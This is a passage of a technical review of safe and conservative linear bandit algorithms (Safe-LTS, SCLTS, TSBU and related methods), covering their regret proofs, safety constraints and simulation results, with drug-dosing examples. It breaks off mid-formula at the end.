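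In the first round there are no data, so $\hat\mu_1 = 0$ and the estimated safe set is a small ball around the origin, cut off where the action set ends. Every action in it is safe because the confidence radius already includes the norm bound $S$. With $d = 2$, $R = S = \lambda = 1$, $T = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the confidence radius is 6.3, so at $C = 0.5$ the longest action allowed is about 0.08. The norm bound alone would certify every action up to length 0.5, but Safe-LTS doesn't use it this way. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) presents a later optimistic algorithm, ROFUL, that does use it this way and never shortens an action below length $C/S$.

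### Why the best action can stay out of reach

The estimated safe set is smaller than the true one, so it may exclude the best action. More data would fix this, but the learner collects data only on the actions it plays.

Suppose each patient gets one of two drugs, at any dose from 0 to 1. Extensive data on drug A have established that a full dose has mean reward 0.3 and no cost. Drug B has never been tried, and its full dose has mean reward 0.9 and cost 0.05. With $C = 0.2$, a full dose of B is the best action. But because B is untried, the learner estimates the cost of a dose $b$ as zero and adds $\beta_t b$ for uncertainty (taking $\lambda = 1$), so the largest dose of B it can certify is $0.2/\beta_t$.

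An optimistic learner confined to the estimated safe set would never give B. The highest plausible reward for B is $\beta_t$ per unit of dose. At the largest certified dose, $\beta_t$ cancels and this reward is 0.2 in every round. Drug A's optimistic score is at least 0.3, so the learner keeps giving A, gets no cost data on B, and loses 0.6 per round indefinitely.

Sampling can escape this trap because a sampled reward can exceed the highest plausible value. If $\eta_t$ is a standard Gaussian, B's sampled reward at the largest certified dose has mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. It exceeds 0.3 in about 7% of rounds, so B gets some trials and its certified dose grows. But this chance falls quickly as the threshold $C$ decreases. At $C = 0.05$, a full dose of B would still be safe, but its sampled reward would exceed 0.3 only about once in a billion rounds.

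### Shrinking the best action and widening the noise

The usual regret proof for linear Thompson sampling requires the draw to be optimistic with some fixed probability in each round. A draw is optimistic if the highest sampled reward among the available actions is at least the true best reward, $x_*^\top\theta_*$. Without a constraint, the best action $x_*$ is always available, so it is enough for the draw to overvalue $x_*$. With a safety constraint, $x_*$ may be outside the estimated safe set, in which case overvaluing it does not make the draw optimistic.

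Moradipari and colleagues replace it with a shorter copy, $\alpha_t x_*$, that is certainly in the set. The centre of the cost ellipsoid is within $\beta_t$ of the true vector $\mu_*$, and the ellipsoid extends another $\beta_t$ from its centre, so every vector in it is within $2\beta_t$ of $\mu_*$. (These distances use the norm $\|\cdot\|_{V_t}$, and the argument assumes that both confidence ellipsoids contain the true vectors.) The worst plausible cost of $\alpha x_*$ is then at most

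$$\alpha\big(x_*^\top\mu_* + 2\beta_t\|x_*\|_{V_t^{-1}}\big) \le \alpha\big(C + 2\beta_t\|x_*\|_{V_t^{-1}}\big),$$

because $x_*$ itself satisfies the constraint. Setting the right-hand side equal to $C$ gives

$$\alpha_t = \Big(1 + \frac{2}{C}\,\beta_t\|x_*\|_{V_t^{-1}}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The learner plays the certified action with the highest sampled reward, so that reward is at least $\alpha_t x_*^\top\tilde\theta_t$. Dividing by $\alpha_t$ shows that the draw is optimistic whenever

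$$x_*^\top\tilde\theta_t \;\ge\; x_*^\top\theta_* + \frac{2}{C}\,\beta_t\|x_*\|_{V_t^{-1}}\,x_*^\top\theta_* .$$

The noise has to make up for two things. The estimate $\hat\theta_t$ may undervalue $x_*$ by as much as $\beta_t\|x_*\|_{V_t^{-1}}$, and the shrinking adds the last term, which is at most $2LS/C$ times the same quantity. This common quantity divides out, leaving a condition on the noise alone:

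$$u^\top\eta_t \ge 1 + \frac{2LS}{C},$$

where $u$ is a vector of length one. The direction of $u$ depends on the unknown $x_*$, so the noise distribution must satisfy the inequality with at least some fixed probability $p$ in every direction. This is the anti-concentration condition. In the unconstrained analysis the threshold is just 1. A matching concentration condition keeps the noise from being much larger than necessary. A Gaussian with standard deviation $1 + 2LS/C$ in each coordinate satisfies both, with $p$ about 0.16.

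The factor $\alpha_t$ appears only in the proof. The learner doesn't know $x_*$ and never computes $\alpha_t$, but it must use the wider noise.

The numbers below use the algorithm's radius $\beta_t(\delta')$ in two dimensions, with $L = S = R = \lambda = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $T = 10{,}000$. They assume that $x_*$ has length one and that all past actions were along its direction.

| | $C = 1$ | $C = 0.5$ | $C = 0.1$ |
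|---|---|---|---|
| Noise factor $1 + 2LS/C$ | 3 | 5 | 21 |
| $\alpha_t$ after 100 rounds | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| $\alpha_t$ after 10,000 rounds | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Standard deviation of the sampled reward of $x_*$, 100 rounds | 2.1 | 3.5 | 14.8 |
| The same, 10,000 rounds | 0.23 | 0.39 | 1.64 |

With $L = S = 1$, no action's constraint value can exceed 1, so every action is safe at $C = 1$, where the factor is 3. Any constraint that could exclude an action needs a larger factor. Without the widening, a standard Gaussian would exceed 3 about once in 740 draws and would effectively never exceed 21.

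The bottom rows show the drawback of the widening. True rewards here are at most 1, but at $C = 0.1$ the sampled reward of the best action still has a standard deviation of 1.64 after that action has been played 10,000 times, so a draw carries little information about which action is best.

Much of this noise may be unnecessary. The proof requires a factor of at least $1 + 2x_*^\top\theta_*/C$, and the formula replaces the unknown best reward $x_*^\top\theta_*$ with $LS$. In the two-drug example the best reward is 0.9, so the substitution raises the factor only slightly. But if the reward and the cost are the same quantity, the best safe reward can't exceed $C$, so a factor of 3 is enough however small $C$ is, while the formula still gives 21 at $C = 0.1$.

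Dividing by $\beta_t\|x_*\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ also makes the exploration phase unnecessary. In the setting of Safe-LUCB, uncertainty about the cost of $x$ depends on how well the learner has explored the direction $Bx$, while the sampling noise depends on how well it has explored $x$. If it has often tried $x$ but rarely anything like $Bx$, the ratio of cost uncertainty to sampling noise can be very large. About $T^{2/3}$ rounds of random exploration keep this ratio to order $T^{1/6}$, and multiplying by the usual $\sqrt T$ gives the $T^{2/3}$ bound. When the learner measures cost directly, each trial of $x$ reduces both together, so the ratio is always one.

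### The regret theorem and its probability

With probability at least $1-\delta$, Safe-LTS satisfies the constraint in all $T$ rounds and its regret is at most

$$\Big(\beta_T + \gamma_T\big(1 + \tfrac{4}{p}\big)\Big)\sqrt{2Td\log\Big(1 + \frac{TL^2}{\lambda}\Big)} + \frac{4\gamma_T}{p}\sqrt{\frac{8TL^2}{\lambda}\log\frac{4}{\delta}} ,$$

where $\beta_T$ is the ellipsoid's radius at confidence $\delta'$ and

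$$\gamma_T = \beta_T\Big(1 + \frac{2LS}{C}\Big)\sqrt{c\,d\log\frac{c'd}{\delta'}}$$

limits how far a draw can fall from the estimate. The constants $c$ and $c'$ depend on the noise distribution. For fixed $L$, $S$ and $C$, the bound grows like $d^{3/2}\sqrt{\log d}\,\sqrt T\,\log^{3/2}T$, which is the known rate for linear Thompson sampling with no constraint at all. Moradipari and colleagues call this "perhaps surprising". The constraint does have a price, but it is in the factor $1 + 2LS/C$, which the order notation hides.

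In two dimensions with $L = S = R = \lambda = 1$, $C = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.05$ and Gaussian noise, the regret bound at $T = 10{,}000$ is about 9.5 million, although no algorithm could lose more than 20,000 in that time. The theorem is useful for understanding how regret grows over very long runs, but it gives no practical limit on the loss in a run of this length.

The probability $1-\delta$ is over the measurement noise and the learner's own draws, with the unknown vectors fixed. It covers the whole run, so $\delta = 0.05$ means at most a 5% chance that *any* round is unsafe, which is much stronger than allowing 5% of rounds to be unsafe. But if the ellipsoid does not contain the true cost vector, the theorem does not limit the number or size of the violations, so one bad estimate could affect many patients in a row.

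The algorithm is more conservative than this guarantee requires. Moradipari and colleagues divide the failure probability among the $T$ rounds, although the theorem of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues already holds for all rounds at once. With $R = 1$, the cost ellipsoid has a radius of 7.8 after 10,000 rounds using $\delta/(6T)$, whereas $\delta/6$ would give 6.3. The larger radius makes the estimated safe set smaller than necessary.

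### What the learner knows beforehand

The known-safe action is the origin, where the constraint value is zero and the safety margin is therefore $C$. No line of the algorithm mentions this action, but without it the first estimated safe set could be empty. In their medical example, Moradipari and colleagues accordingly assume that the doctor knows some harmless, though possibly ineffective, therapies.

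The regret proof also depends on the shape of the action set. The preprint assumes that the set is convex. The formal assumption in the published version requires only that it be star-convex around the origin, which means that the learner may scale down any permitted action. Doses of separate drugs satisfy this, even if patients can't take two drugs at once. A choice between operating and not operating doesn't, because an operation can't be scaled down. The shrunken copy $\alpha_t x_*$ would not be in the action set, so the proof would fail.

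The learner also needs $C$, the bounds $L$, $R$ and $S$ from the ellipsoid formula, and the number of rounds $T$, which it uses to set $\delta'$. The bound $S$ must cover both unknown vectors. Costs and rewards must be linear, the unknown vectors must not change over time, and the measurement errors must average zero whatever the learner did before.

If $S$ is too low, the cost ellipsoid may be too small and the safety guarantee no longer holds. A higher value than necessary keeps the guarantee but slows learning, which increases regret. With $C = 0.5$, $L = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, raising $S$ from 1 to 2 increases the ellipsoid's radius by 1 and takes the noise factor from 5 to 9.

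### Simulations

In the preprint, Moradipari and colleagues ran 10,000-round simulations with $R = 0.1$ and actions in $[-1,1]^4$ ($[-1,1]^2$ in the published version). They drew $\theta_*$ and $\mu_*$ from a standard Gaussian and $C$ uniformly between 0 and 1. Averaged over 20 random problems, the regret of Safe-LTS was of the same order as that of an ordinary linear Thompson sampler given the true safe set. So the estimated set seems to have grown quickly enough to include good actions.

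A variant that steadily reduces the noise to zero over the run did better than the standard algorithm. This fits the table above, where the shrinking matters less as data accumulate. Moradipari and colleagues do not prove a regret bound for this variant, but it is as safe as the original because certification does not use the noise.

Safe-LTS also had lower average regret than Safe-LUCB over 30 random problems, and its results varied much less from problem to problem. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Safe-LUCB was designed for a problem without cost measurements, and the simulations used a modified version of it, based on a different norm, to keep the computation manageable.

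The other two baselines have no exploration phase. "Naive Safe-LUCB" picks the most optimistic action in the estimated safe set, like the learner that got stuck on drug A, and Safe-LTS always outperformed it. "Inflated Naive Safe-LUCB" enlarges the confidence ellipsoid by the same factor, $1 + 2LS/C$, that Safe-LTS applies to its noise. It outperformed Safe-LTS on randomly generated problems, but on one two-dimensional problem with $C = 0.0615$ its regret was almost linear, while Safe-LTS did well.

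From this, Moradipari and colleagues conclude that the randomness of Thompson sampling is crucial for expanding the safe set. That looks too strong. They write that they know of no way to adapt their proof to the inflated method, but the shrinking argument seems to carry over directly, provided the inflation applies only to the reward ellipsoid. The inflated score of $\alpha_t x_*$ is at least

$$\alpha_t\Big(x_*^\top\theta_* + \frac{2LS}{C}\,\beta_t\|x_*\|_{V_t^{-1}}\Big) \ge x_*^\top\theta_* ,$$

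so the method is optimistic in every round, and the standard analysis then gives regret of order $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. In the two-drug example with $C = 0.2$, the inflated score of drug B is 2.2, and the learner tries B as soon as it knows A well enough.

Hutchinson and colleagues cite two later optimistic algorithms that enlarge the reward confidence set by a fixed constant and have proven regret bounds of order $d\sqrt T$, better than the Safe-LTS bound by a factor of $\sqrt d$. The nearly linear curve is consistent with such a bound. In that problem the factor $1 + 2LS/C$ is at least 29, so regret could grow almost linearly for a long time before the square-root rate became visible. Widening, by whichever method, appears to get the learner out of the trap. Sampling still has a practical advantage, because a sampled linear reward is easier to maximise than an upper confidence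 bound.

ROFUL avoids the fixed factor by finding the most promising action among those that might be safe, then scaling it down until it is certified safe. Its regret bound still grows like $1/C$, but Hutchinson and colleagues found that ROFUL did better than the fixed-factor approach when the constraint was less restrictive.

In another experiment, Moradipari and colleagues lowered $C$ from 1 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, with $\theta_* = (0.3, 0.8)$, $\mu_* = (0.2, 0.7)$ and actions in $[-1,1]^2$. Regret rose as $C$ fell, as the theorem suggests. The largest value of $\mu_*^\top x$ over these actions is 0.9, so the constraint excludes nothing at $C = 1$ or $C = 0.9$, and the best action is the same. Any extra regret at $C = 0.9$ therefore comes only from the learner's caution and its wider noise.

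Another research group, Gangrade and Saligrama, ran Safe-LTS 100 times for 50,000 rounds each, in nine dimensions with nine unknown constraints, and saw no violations. They set $\delta = 0.1$, which allows at least one unsafe round in up to a tenth of runs. Their noise vectors had length 0.5, but the anti-concentration condition requires a length of at least 8.4 some of the time. The regret theorem therefore doesn't apply to these runs, although the safety guarantee does.

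The earlier *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2022) compared Safe-LTS with DOSLB, which enforces constraints softly, on a problem where the origin has a margin of 1/2. Safe-LTS again had no violations, while DOSLB's violations totalled about 800 over 10,000 rounds. However, Safe-LTS lost almost four times that amount in reward. Whether that trade-off is reasonable depends on how much harm a unit of violation does.

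## SCLTS: staying near a baseline in every round

Safe-LTS needs a separate cost measurement. If the worry is only that a new treatment may work less well than the existing one, a per-round constraint can apply to the reward itself. In *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, Moradipari and colleagues require

$$x_t^\top\theta_* \ge (1-\alpha)\,r_{b_t}$$

in every round, where $r_{b_t}$ is the expected reward of the baseline action in that same round. Their algorithm is stage-wise conservative linear Thompson sampling, or SCLTS.

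SCLTS's per-round constraint is stricter than the cumulative constraint in conservative bandits. If the baseline's reward is 0.5 per round and $\alpha = 0.2$, the floor is 0.4 in every round.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Running total | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Total required | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The sequence meets the cumulative requirement in all five rounds, even though the fifth patient gets a treatment far below the floor. A learner that meets the floor in every round always meets the cumulative requirement too.

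*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) introduced the per-round version and compared its algorithm, SEGE, with CLUCB in 250 simulated runs. CLUCB broke the per-round floor early on. SEGE never did, but its regret grew faster at first.

### One round of the algorithm

SCLTS uses the linear model with one unknown vector, $\theta_*$. The learner also has bounds $r_l$ and $r_h$ on the baseline's reward and a lower bound $\kappa_l$ on the gap between the best action and the baseline, which may be zero. In each round it does the following:

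1. It computes $V_t$ and $\hat\theta_t$, and draws a sampled vector $\tilde\theta_t$ around the estimate, as in Safe-LTS.
2. It forms the estimated safe set, the actions with $x^\top\hat\theta_t - \beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}} \ge (1-\alpha)r_{b_t}$.
3. If this set is non-empty, it finds the action in the set with the highest sampled reward.
4. It plays that action if the smallest eigenvalue of $V_t$ is at least $\big(2L\beta_t/(\kappa_l+\alpha r_l)\big)^2$.
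5. If the set is empty or the eigenvalue is too small, it plays the mixture $(1-\rho)x_{b_t} + \rho\,\zeta_t$, where $\zeta_t$ is random noise.

The smallest eigenvalue of $V_t$ measures how much data the learner has in the direction it has explored least.

The zero vector was always available in Safe-LTS, but in SCLTS its reward of zero is below the floor. With no data, the estimated safe set is empty. Even the baseline is excluded, because the ellipsoid doesn't use the baseline's known reward. The learner therefore has to begin with mixtures.

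### How much noise the baseline can carry

The noise vector has length one and mean zero. At worst it points directly against $\theta_*$ and has a reward of $-S$, so the mixture earns at least $(1-\rho)r_{b_t} - \rho S$. This meets the floor whenever

$$\rho \le \frac{\alpha\, r_{b_t}}{S + r_{b_t}} .$$

The learner uses $\rho = \alpha r_l/(S+r_h)$, which is never larger than the largest safe mixing weight. The safety argument doesn't rely on a confidence set, so the mixture is safe from the first round, provided that $S$ and the baseline bounds are correct.

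In one simulation by Moradipari and colleagues, the actions are the vectors of length at most one in the plane, $\theta_* = (0.5, 0.4)$, the baseline is $(0.6, 0.5)$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. The baseline earns 0.5, the floor is 0.4 and the best action earns 0.64. With $S = 1$ and exact bounds on the baseline's reward, $\rho$ would be 0.067, and the mixture would earn 0.467 on average and never less than 0.424.

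Without noise, a fixed baseline would give the learner data in only one direction. The noise adds some information about every other direction, but the amount is small because it depends on $\rho^2$. On average, each mixture in the example adds 0.0022 to the smallest eigenvalue.

### Why the eigenvalue test admits the best action

The best action $x_*$ is always safe here, because it earns at least as much as the baseline. Its reward exceeds the floor by $\kappa_{b_t} + \alpha r_{b_t}$, where $\kappa_{b_t}$ is its advantage over the baseline. The estimated safe set may still exclude it if the learner is too uncertain about its reward.

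As in the Safe-LTS proof, every vector in the ellipsoid is within $2\beta_t$ of the true one, so $x_*$ passes if

$$2\beta_t\|x_*\|_{V_t^{-1}} \le \kappa_{b_t} + \alpha r_{b_t}.$$

The norm on the left is at most $L$ divided by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue. Substituting this and the lower bounds $\kappa_l$ and $r_l$ gives the threshold in step 4.

Once $x_*$ is available, the usual analysis of linear Thompson sampling applies, and the sampling noise doesn't need the extra widening used in Safe-LTS. (The printed regret bound still has a factor $1 + 2/C$. This problem has no $C$, so the factor looks like a leftover from the earlier paper.) The same approach would not work for Safe-LTS in general, because its best action may lie exactly on the safety limit, where no finite amount of data could show that it is safe.

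The eigenvalue test is used in the regret proof, and safety doesn't depend on it. It can also take many rounds to pass. In the example, with $R = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a run of a million rounds, the learner plays about 97,000 mixtures before the smallest eigenvalue reaches the threshold. The best action would qualify for the estimated safe set after about 400 mixtures, because it points in almost the same direction as the baseline. But the learner doesn't know which action is best, so the test requires good data in every direction.

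### Regret, and the comparison with SEGE

The regret has two parts. The sampled actions contribute at most order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{\log d}\,\sqrt T\,\log^{3/2}T$, as in Safe-LTS. Each mixture adds at most a constant, and with high probability their number is at most

$$\left(\frac{2L\beta_T}{\rho\,\sigma_\zeta(\kappa_l+\alpha r_l)}\right)^2$$

plus two terms that allow for unlucky noise, where $\sigma_\zeta^2$ is the smallest variance of $\zeta_t$ in any direction. The displayed term is the eigenvalue threshold divided by the average gain per mixture. Since $\beta_T^2$ grows like $\log T$, so does the number of mixtures.

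In the example, the full bound is about 230,000 mixtures in a million rounds. The number of mixtures rises steeply as $\alpha$ falls, because a smaller $\alpha$ both raises the threshold and reduces the permitted noise. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the learner would need about 640,000 mixtures before its first sampled action.

SCLTS took the idea of mixing random noise into a safe action from SEGE (safe exploration and greedy exploitation). SEGE first uses the baseline as its safe action, then switches to the action with the highest lower confidence bound once that bound is at least the baseline's guaranteed reward. When it isn't exploring, SEGE plays the best action under its current estimate, if that action is certifiably safe. Greedy play may not explore enough by itself, so SEGE requires the smallest eigenvalue to grow like $\sqrt t$, and its bound on the number of exploration rounds is of order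 $\sqrt T$. SCLTS needs only order $\log T$ such rounds because its sampled actions also explore.

This doesn't improve the order of the total regret. Khezeli and Bitar prove an expected regret bound of order $\sqrt T\log T$ for SEGE, which is slightly better in $T$ than the high-probability bound for SCLTS. Moradipari and colleagues prove the same logarithmic count for SCLUCB, so the count isn't specific to Thompson sampling. SCLUCB replaces the sampled choice with an optimistic one and has regret of order $d\sqrt T\log T$.

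### What the simulations showed

In two dimensions with $\alpha = 0.2$, averaged over 100 runs, SEGE's regret grew faster at the start than SCLTS's and varied much more from problem to problem. Moradipari and colleagues attribute the difference to the randomness of the sampler, as they did for Safe-LTS, but SCLUCB's regret was also stable. Over 10,000 rounds, SCLTS had lower regret for larger $\alpha$, as expected.

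In the run with $\theta_* = (0.5, 0.4)$, the expected reward started near 0.475, rose as the learner moved to sampled actions, and stayed above 0.4 throughout the 3,000 rounds shown. The rise is hard to reconcile with the algorithm as printed. After 3,000 mixtures the smallest eigenvalue would be about 8, but the test requires at least 69 even with noiseless measurements. The simulated version presumably used a looser test, or none. That change wouldn't affect safety, but the regret theorem wouldn't cover the simulated version.

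Moradipari and colleagues also used the bound $S = 1$ on the length of $\theta_*$, but they drew $\theta_*$ from a standard Gaussian, and a two-dimensional draw is longer than 1 about 61% of the time. Unless they rescaled the draws, many of the runs were outside the safety guarantee.

### When the baseline's reward is unknown

A second version, SCLTS2, estimates the baseline's reward along with everything else. An action passes if its lowest plausible reward is at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's highest plausible reward:

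$$\min_{v\in\mathcal{E}_t} x^\top v \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\max_{v\in\mathcal{E}_t} x_{b_t}^\top v ,$$

where $\mathcal{E}_t$ is the confidence ellipsoid for $\theta_*$. The eigenvalue threshold rises by a factor of $(2-\alpha)^2$, which Moradipari and colleagues describe as the whole price of not knowing the reward. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the factor is 3.24. The permitted noise also falls, from $\alpha r_l/(S+r_h)$ to $\alpha r_l/(S+1)$, because the learner now uses 1 as its upper bound on the baseline's reward. Together the two changes delay the first sampled action in the example from about round 97,000 to about round 580,000.

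Cheng's direct bound on the difference was designed for the cumulative problem but would also be valid in a single round. In the example, separate bounds allow for uncertainty about vectors with a combined length of 1.62, while the difference $x_* - 0.8x_b$ has a length of only 0.38.

SCLTS2 still needs the lower bound $r_l$ on the baseline's reward, because $r_l$ determines how much noise is safe. If a designer sets $r_l$ too high, the mixtures may fall below the floor, and no later test would catch this.

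### What the assumptions exclude

The bound $r_l$ must also be positive. If the baseline's reward is zero, the floor is also zero, which leaves no room for noise. If the reward is $-1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the floor is $-0.8$, so the baseline itself violates the constraint. SEGE avoids this by using a fixed floor $b$ below a known lower bound $b_0$ on the baseline's reward. The difference $b_0 - b$ is the room for exploration in each round, and neither $b_0$ nor $b$ has to be positive. SEGE doesn't need to know the baseline's exact reward either.

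SCLTS assumes that the action set is convex and contains every vector of length at most one, so that both the noise and the mixture are permitted actions. Drug doses don't satisfy this assumption, because the unit ball includes negative doses. The proof probably doesn't need the whole ball. It would be enough to mix the baseline with random permitted actions that together cover every direction, and to adjust $\rho$ for their length. SEGE draws its noise from the surface of the action set in this way, but its analysis requires that set to be an ellipsoid.

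Convexity is harder to do without, since some actions, such as surgery, can't be performed in part. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) uses a finite list of actions and randomizes between them, choosing a risky action with small probability and the baseline otherwise. Its constraint must hold in each context separately, so a low-risk patient can't offset a high-risk one, but it still averages over the random choice of action.

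Moradipari and colleagues also extend SCLTS to a separate safety measure with its own unknown vector $\mu_*$ and noisy measurements. In this version, they assume the action with the highest reward scores at least as well as the baseline on the safety measure. This assumption rules out the difficult case that Safe-LTS addresses, in which the most effective treatment is too toxic.

### Many agents and many tasks

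*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) extends SCLUCB to a network of $N$ agents. All agents play the same action, each sees its own reward, and they exchange information with their neighbours to estimate the average reward. The constraint applies only to that average. If the baseline gives a reward of 0.5 at each of two hospitals and a new treatment would give 0.8 at one and 0.1 at the other, the new average of 0.45 is above a floor of 0.4, but patients at the second hospital do much worse than under the baseline.

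The extension keeps the assumptions that the baseline reward is known and has a positive lower bound. It drops the unit ball from the stated assumptions, but the algorithm still adds noise of length one, so the mixture may not be a permitted action.

Afsharrad and colleagues report that collaboration reduces regret by a factor of $1/\sqrt N$, but their confidence radius contains two terms that don't shrink with $N$. With the parameters of their experiments, those terms make up about 3.48 of a total radius of roughly 3.5, even for a single agent. The measured estimation error after 1,000 rounds fell from 0.00326 with one agent to 0.00055 with 100 agents, but only to 0.00052 with 1,000 agents. The constraint on the average held in every network configuration they tested.

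*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) considers several tasks, each with its own reward vector and its own floor that the learner must meet in every round. The vectors share a low-dimensional structure, so data from one task help with the others. The learner first plays noisy baseline actions, then estimates all the vectors jointly and plays the best action under the current estimate.

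After the first phase, safety depends on the estimates being accurate enough, because the algorithm doesn't check individual actions against a confidence set. The proof that the estimates are accurate enough assumes that the feature vectors of the chosen actions are independent standard Gaussians. Lin and Moothedath acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive once the learner starts choosing greedily.

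The SCLTS paper states that its guarantees still hold when the baseline reward is unknown, if the learner has upper and lower bounds on it. The paper uses the upper bound to set the number of estimation steps for the greedy phase. The safety inequality is hardest to satisfy when the baseline's reward is low, so the lower bound seems to be the one needed for safety.

In the experiments, the new method consistently met the constraint, as did SCLTS run separately on each task, but SCLTS had higher regret. Two methods that ignored the constraint had lower regret but violated it many times. The reward noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001, which makes accurate estimates, and therefore safe greedy play, much easier.

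## Posterior quantiles: why sampling the risk of each arm fails

Safe-LTS and SCLTS approach an uncertain action gradually, by scaling it down or by mixing a little noise into a safe one. A surgeon choosing between two operations can do neither, and the results of one operation may reveal nothing about the other. Chen and colleagues study this case. Their learner has $K$ separate arms, each with an unknown mean reward $\mu_k$ and an unknown mean risk $\nu_k$, such as the probability of a serious side effect. An arm is safe if $\nu_k \le C$, and the best arm is the safe arm with the highest mean reward, $\mu^*$. They define regret as

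$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t},\ \nu_{a_t} - C\big),$$

so each round costs whichever is larger, the lost reward or the excess risk. A high reward can't make up for excess risk.

### Comparing a draw with a fixed threshold

The obvious Bayesian rule is to sample risk the way Thompson sampling samples reward. In each round, the learner draws a risk for every arm from that arm's Beta posterior and admits the arms whose draws are at most $C$. It then uses ordinary Thompson sampling on rewards to choose among the admitted arms.

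Suppose the threshold $C$ is 0.3 and the best arm has caused 300 side effects in 1,000 plays. With a flat prior, the posterior is Beta(301, 701), and a draw from it exceeds 0.3 about 51% of the time. After 300,000 side effects in a million plays, the figure would be 50%. More data narrow the posterior around $C$, with half its weight on each side.

In a real run, the observed rate would differ slightly from the true rate. With 320 side effects in 1,000 plays, the rule would exclude the arm 92% of the time, and with 280, only 8%. Errors in the two directions are about equally likely, so the average exclusion probability stays near one half. If the next-best arm loses 0.2 per round, regret keeps growing by about 0.1 per round.

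Reward draws don't have this problem because the learner compares them with each other. If two arms have different mean rewards, their posteriors eventually separate, and the better arm has the higher draw almost every time. But if the best arm's risk equals the threshold, its risk posterior never separates from the threshold.

A near tie causes the same problem as an exact tie, and the problem lasts for many plays. If the arm's true risk is 0.29 and the observed rate matches it, the rule still excludes the arm 25% of the time after 1,000 plays and 1.4% of the time after 10,000. Near ties are plausible in medicine, where stronger doses tend to be both more effective and more toxic.

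Chen and colleagues simulated the rule with three arms, each with equal mean reward and mean risk (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7). They ran it 200 times for 10,000 rounds at each of ten thresholds from 0.5 upwards. At 0.5, where the middle arm is the best safe arm and its risk is exactly at the limit, average regret grew linearly. Regret fell as the threshold rose, roughly with the inverse square of the best safe arm's safety margin while that margin was small, and sampling the risk did little harm when the margin was large.

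They also tried adding slack of $c\sqrt{\log t}$ posterior standard deviations to the threshold, for values of $c$ from 1/8 to 8. Regret was again large and linear for every $c$ of at least 1/2. This is hard to explain, because at $c = 2$ the arm with risk 0.7 should have too little slack to be admitted after a few hundred plays, and the best arm should nearly always have enough. Chen and colleagues call the plot "very preliminary", and it is probably weak evidence against the idea.

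Sampling toxicity does work for a different goal. In *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials*, Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere (2019) look for the dose whose toxicity is *closest* to a target. Their algorithm draws a toxicity for each dose and gives the next patient the dose whose draw is nearest the target. It now compares the draws' distances with each other, and they prove that the expected number of patients given any wrong dose grows only logarithmically. But this objective treats overshooting and undershooting alike. If the target is 0.3 and the doses have toxicities 0.2 and 0.38, the best dose under this objective is the one that exceeds the target.

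### Replacing the draw with a low quantile

To keep the threshold as a limit, Chen and colleagues replace the random draw with a low quantile of the posterior. The idea comes from BayesUCB, an earlier algorithm that ranks arms by posterior quantiles of their rewards. Suppose that by round $t$ an arm has had $N$ plays and $S$ harmful outcomes. Their algorithm, TSBU, then does the following:

1. It computes $L$, the $\delta$-quantile of a Beta($S$, $N-S+1$) distribution, or sets $L = 0$ if $S = 0$.
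2. It admits the arm if $L \le C$.
3. It draws a reward for each admitted arm from that arm's reward posterior and plays the arm with the highest draw.

The regret proof uses the level

$$\delta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{8N}\; t\,\log^3 t}.$$

An arm fails the test only when the probability that it is safe falls below $\delta$. At round 10,000, for an arm with 1,000 plays, $\delta$ is about 1.4 in a billion. The arm with 300 side effects passes easily, and it would need about 390 to fail.

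The level has to fall over time. With a fixed level of 5%, the test would exclude a best arm whose risk is at the threshold in about 5% of rounds on average, so regret would still be linear.

The test is in effect frequentist, though it uses a posterior quantile. A flat prior would give Beta($S+1$, $N-S+1$), which Chen and colleagues shift slightly for technical convenience. This shift makes $L$ exactly the standard lower confidence limit for a binomial rate. The test therefore depends on the probability that an arm with risk $C$ would cause $S$ or more harmful outcomes in $N$ plays, which doesn't depend on any prior belief about the arm. An informative prior would remove this protection if it were wrong.

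When actions are continuous, the learner can't compute a quantile for each one separately. Gangrade and Saligrama interpret sampling the constraints repeatedly as an efficient way to compute these quantiles jointly.

### How many unsafe plays

The bounds depend on how hard it is to tell two rates apart, which the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures:

$$d(u,v) = (1-u)\log\frac{1-u}{1-v} + u\log\frac{u}{v}.$$

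Let $D_k = d(\mu_k,\mu^*)$ if arm $k$ has a lower mean reward than the best arm, and zero otherwise. Let $G_k = d(\nu_k, C)$ if the arm is unsafe, and zero otherwise. For yes-or-no outcomes, TSBU's expected number of plays of a wrong arm is at most about

$$\frac{\log T}{\max\{D_k,\ \tfrac{2}{3}G_k\}},$$

plus terms that grow more slowly. Multiplying by the arm's cost per round and adding up the arms gives a logarithmic bound on regret. Adding up the plays of the unsafe arms gives a logarithmic bound on the number of unsafe plays. These bounds hold for any fixed means, not just on average over a prior, but they limit only expected values. The factor 2/3 comes from the cautious choice of $\delta$.

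Suppose the risk threshold is 0.3 and an unsafe arm has a higher reward than the best safe arm. If the unsafe arm's risk is 0.5, the main term allows about 160 plays of it in 10,000 rounds. If its risk is 0.31, the main term allows 58,000 plays, which is more than the number of rounds and therefore no limit, although the arm's risk is only 0.01 above the threshold.

Most of these unsafe plays are unavoidable. Chen and colleagues prove that any algorithm that rarely plays wrong arms, on every problem with independent rewards and risks, must in the long run play arm $k$ at least about

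$$\frac{\log T}{D_k + G_k}$$

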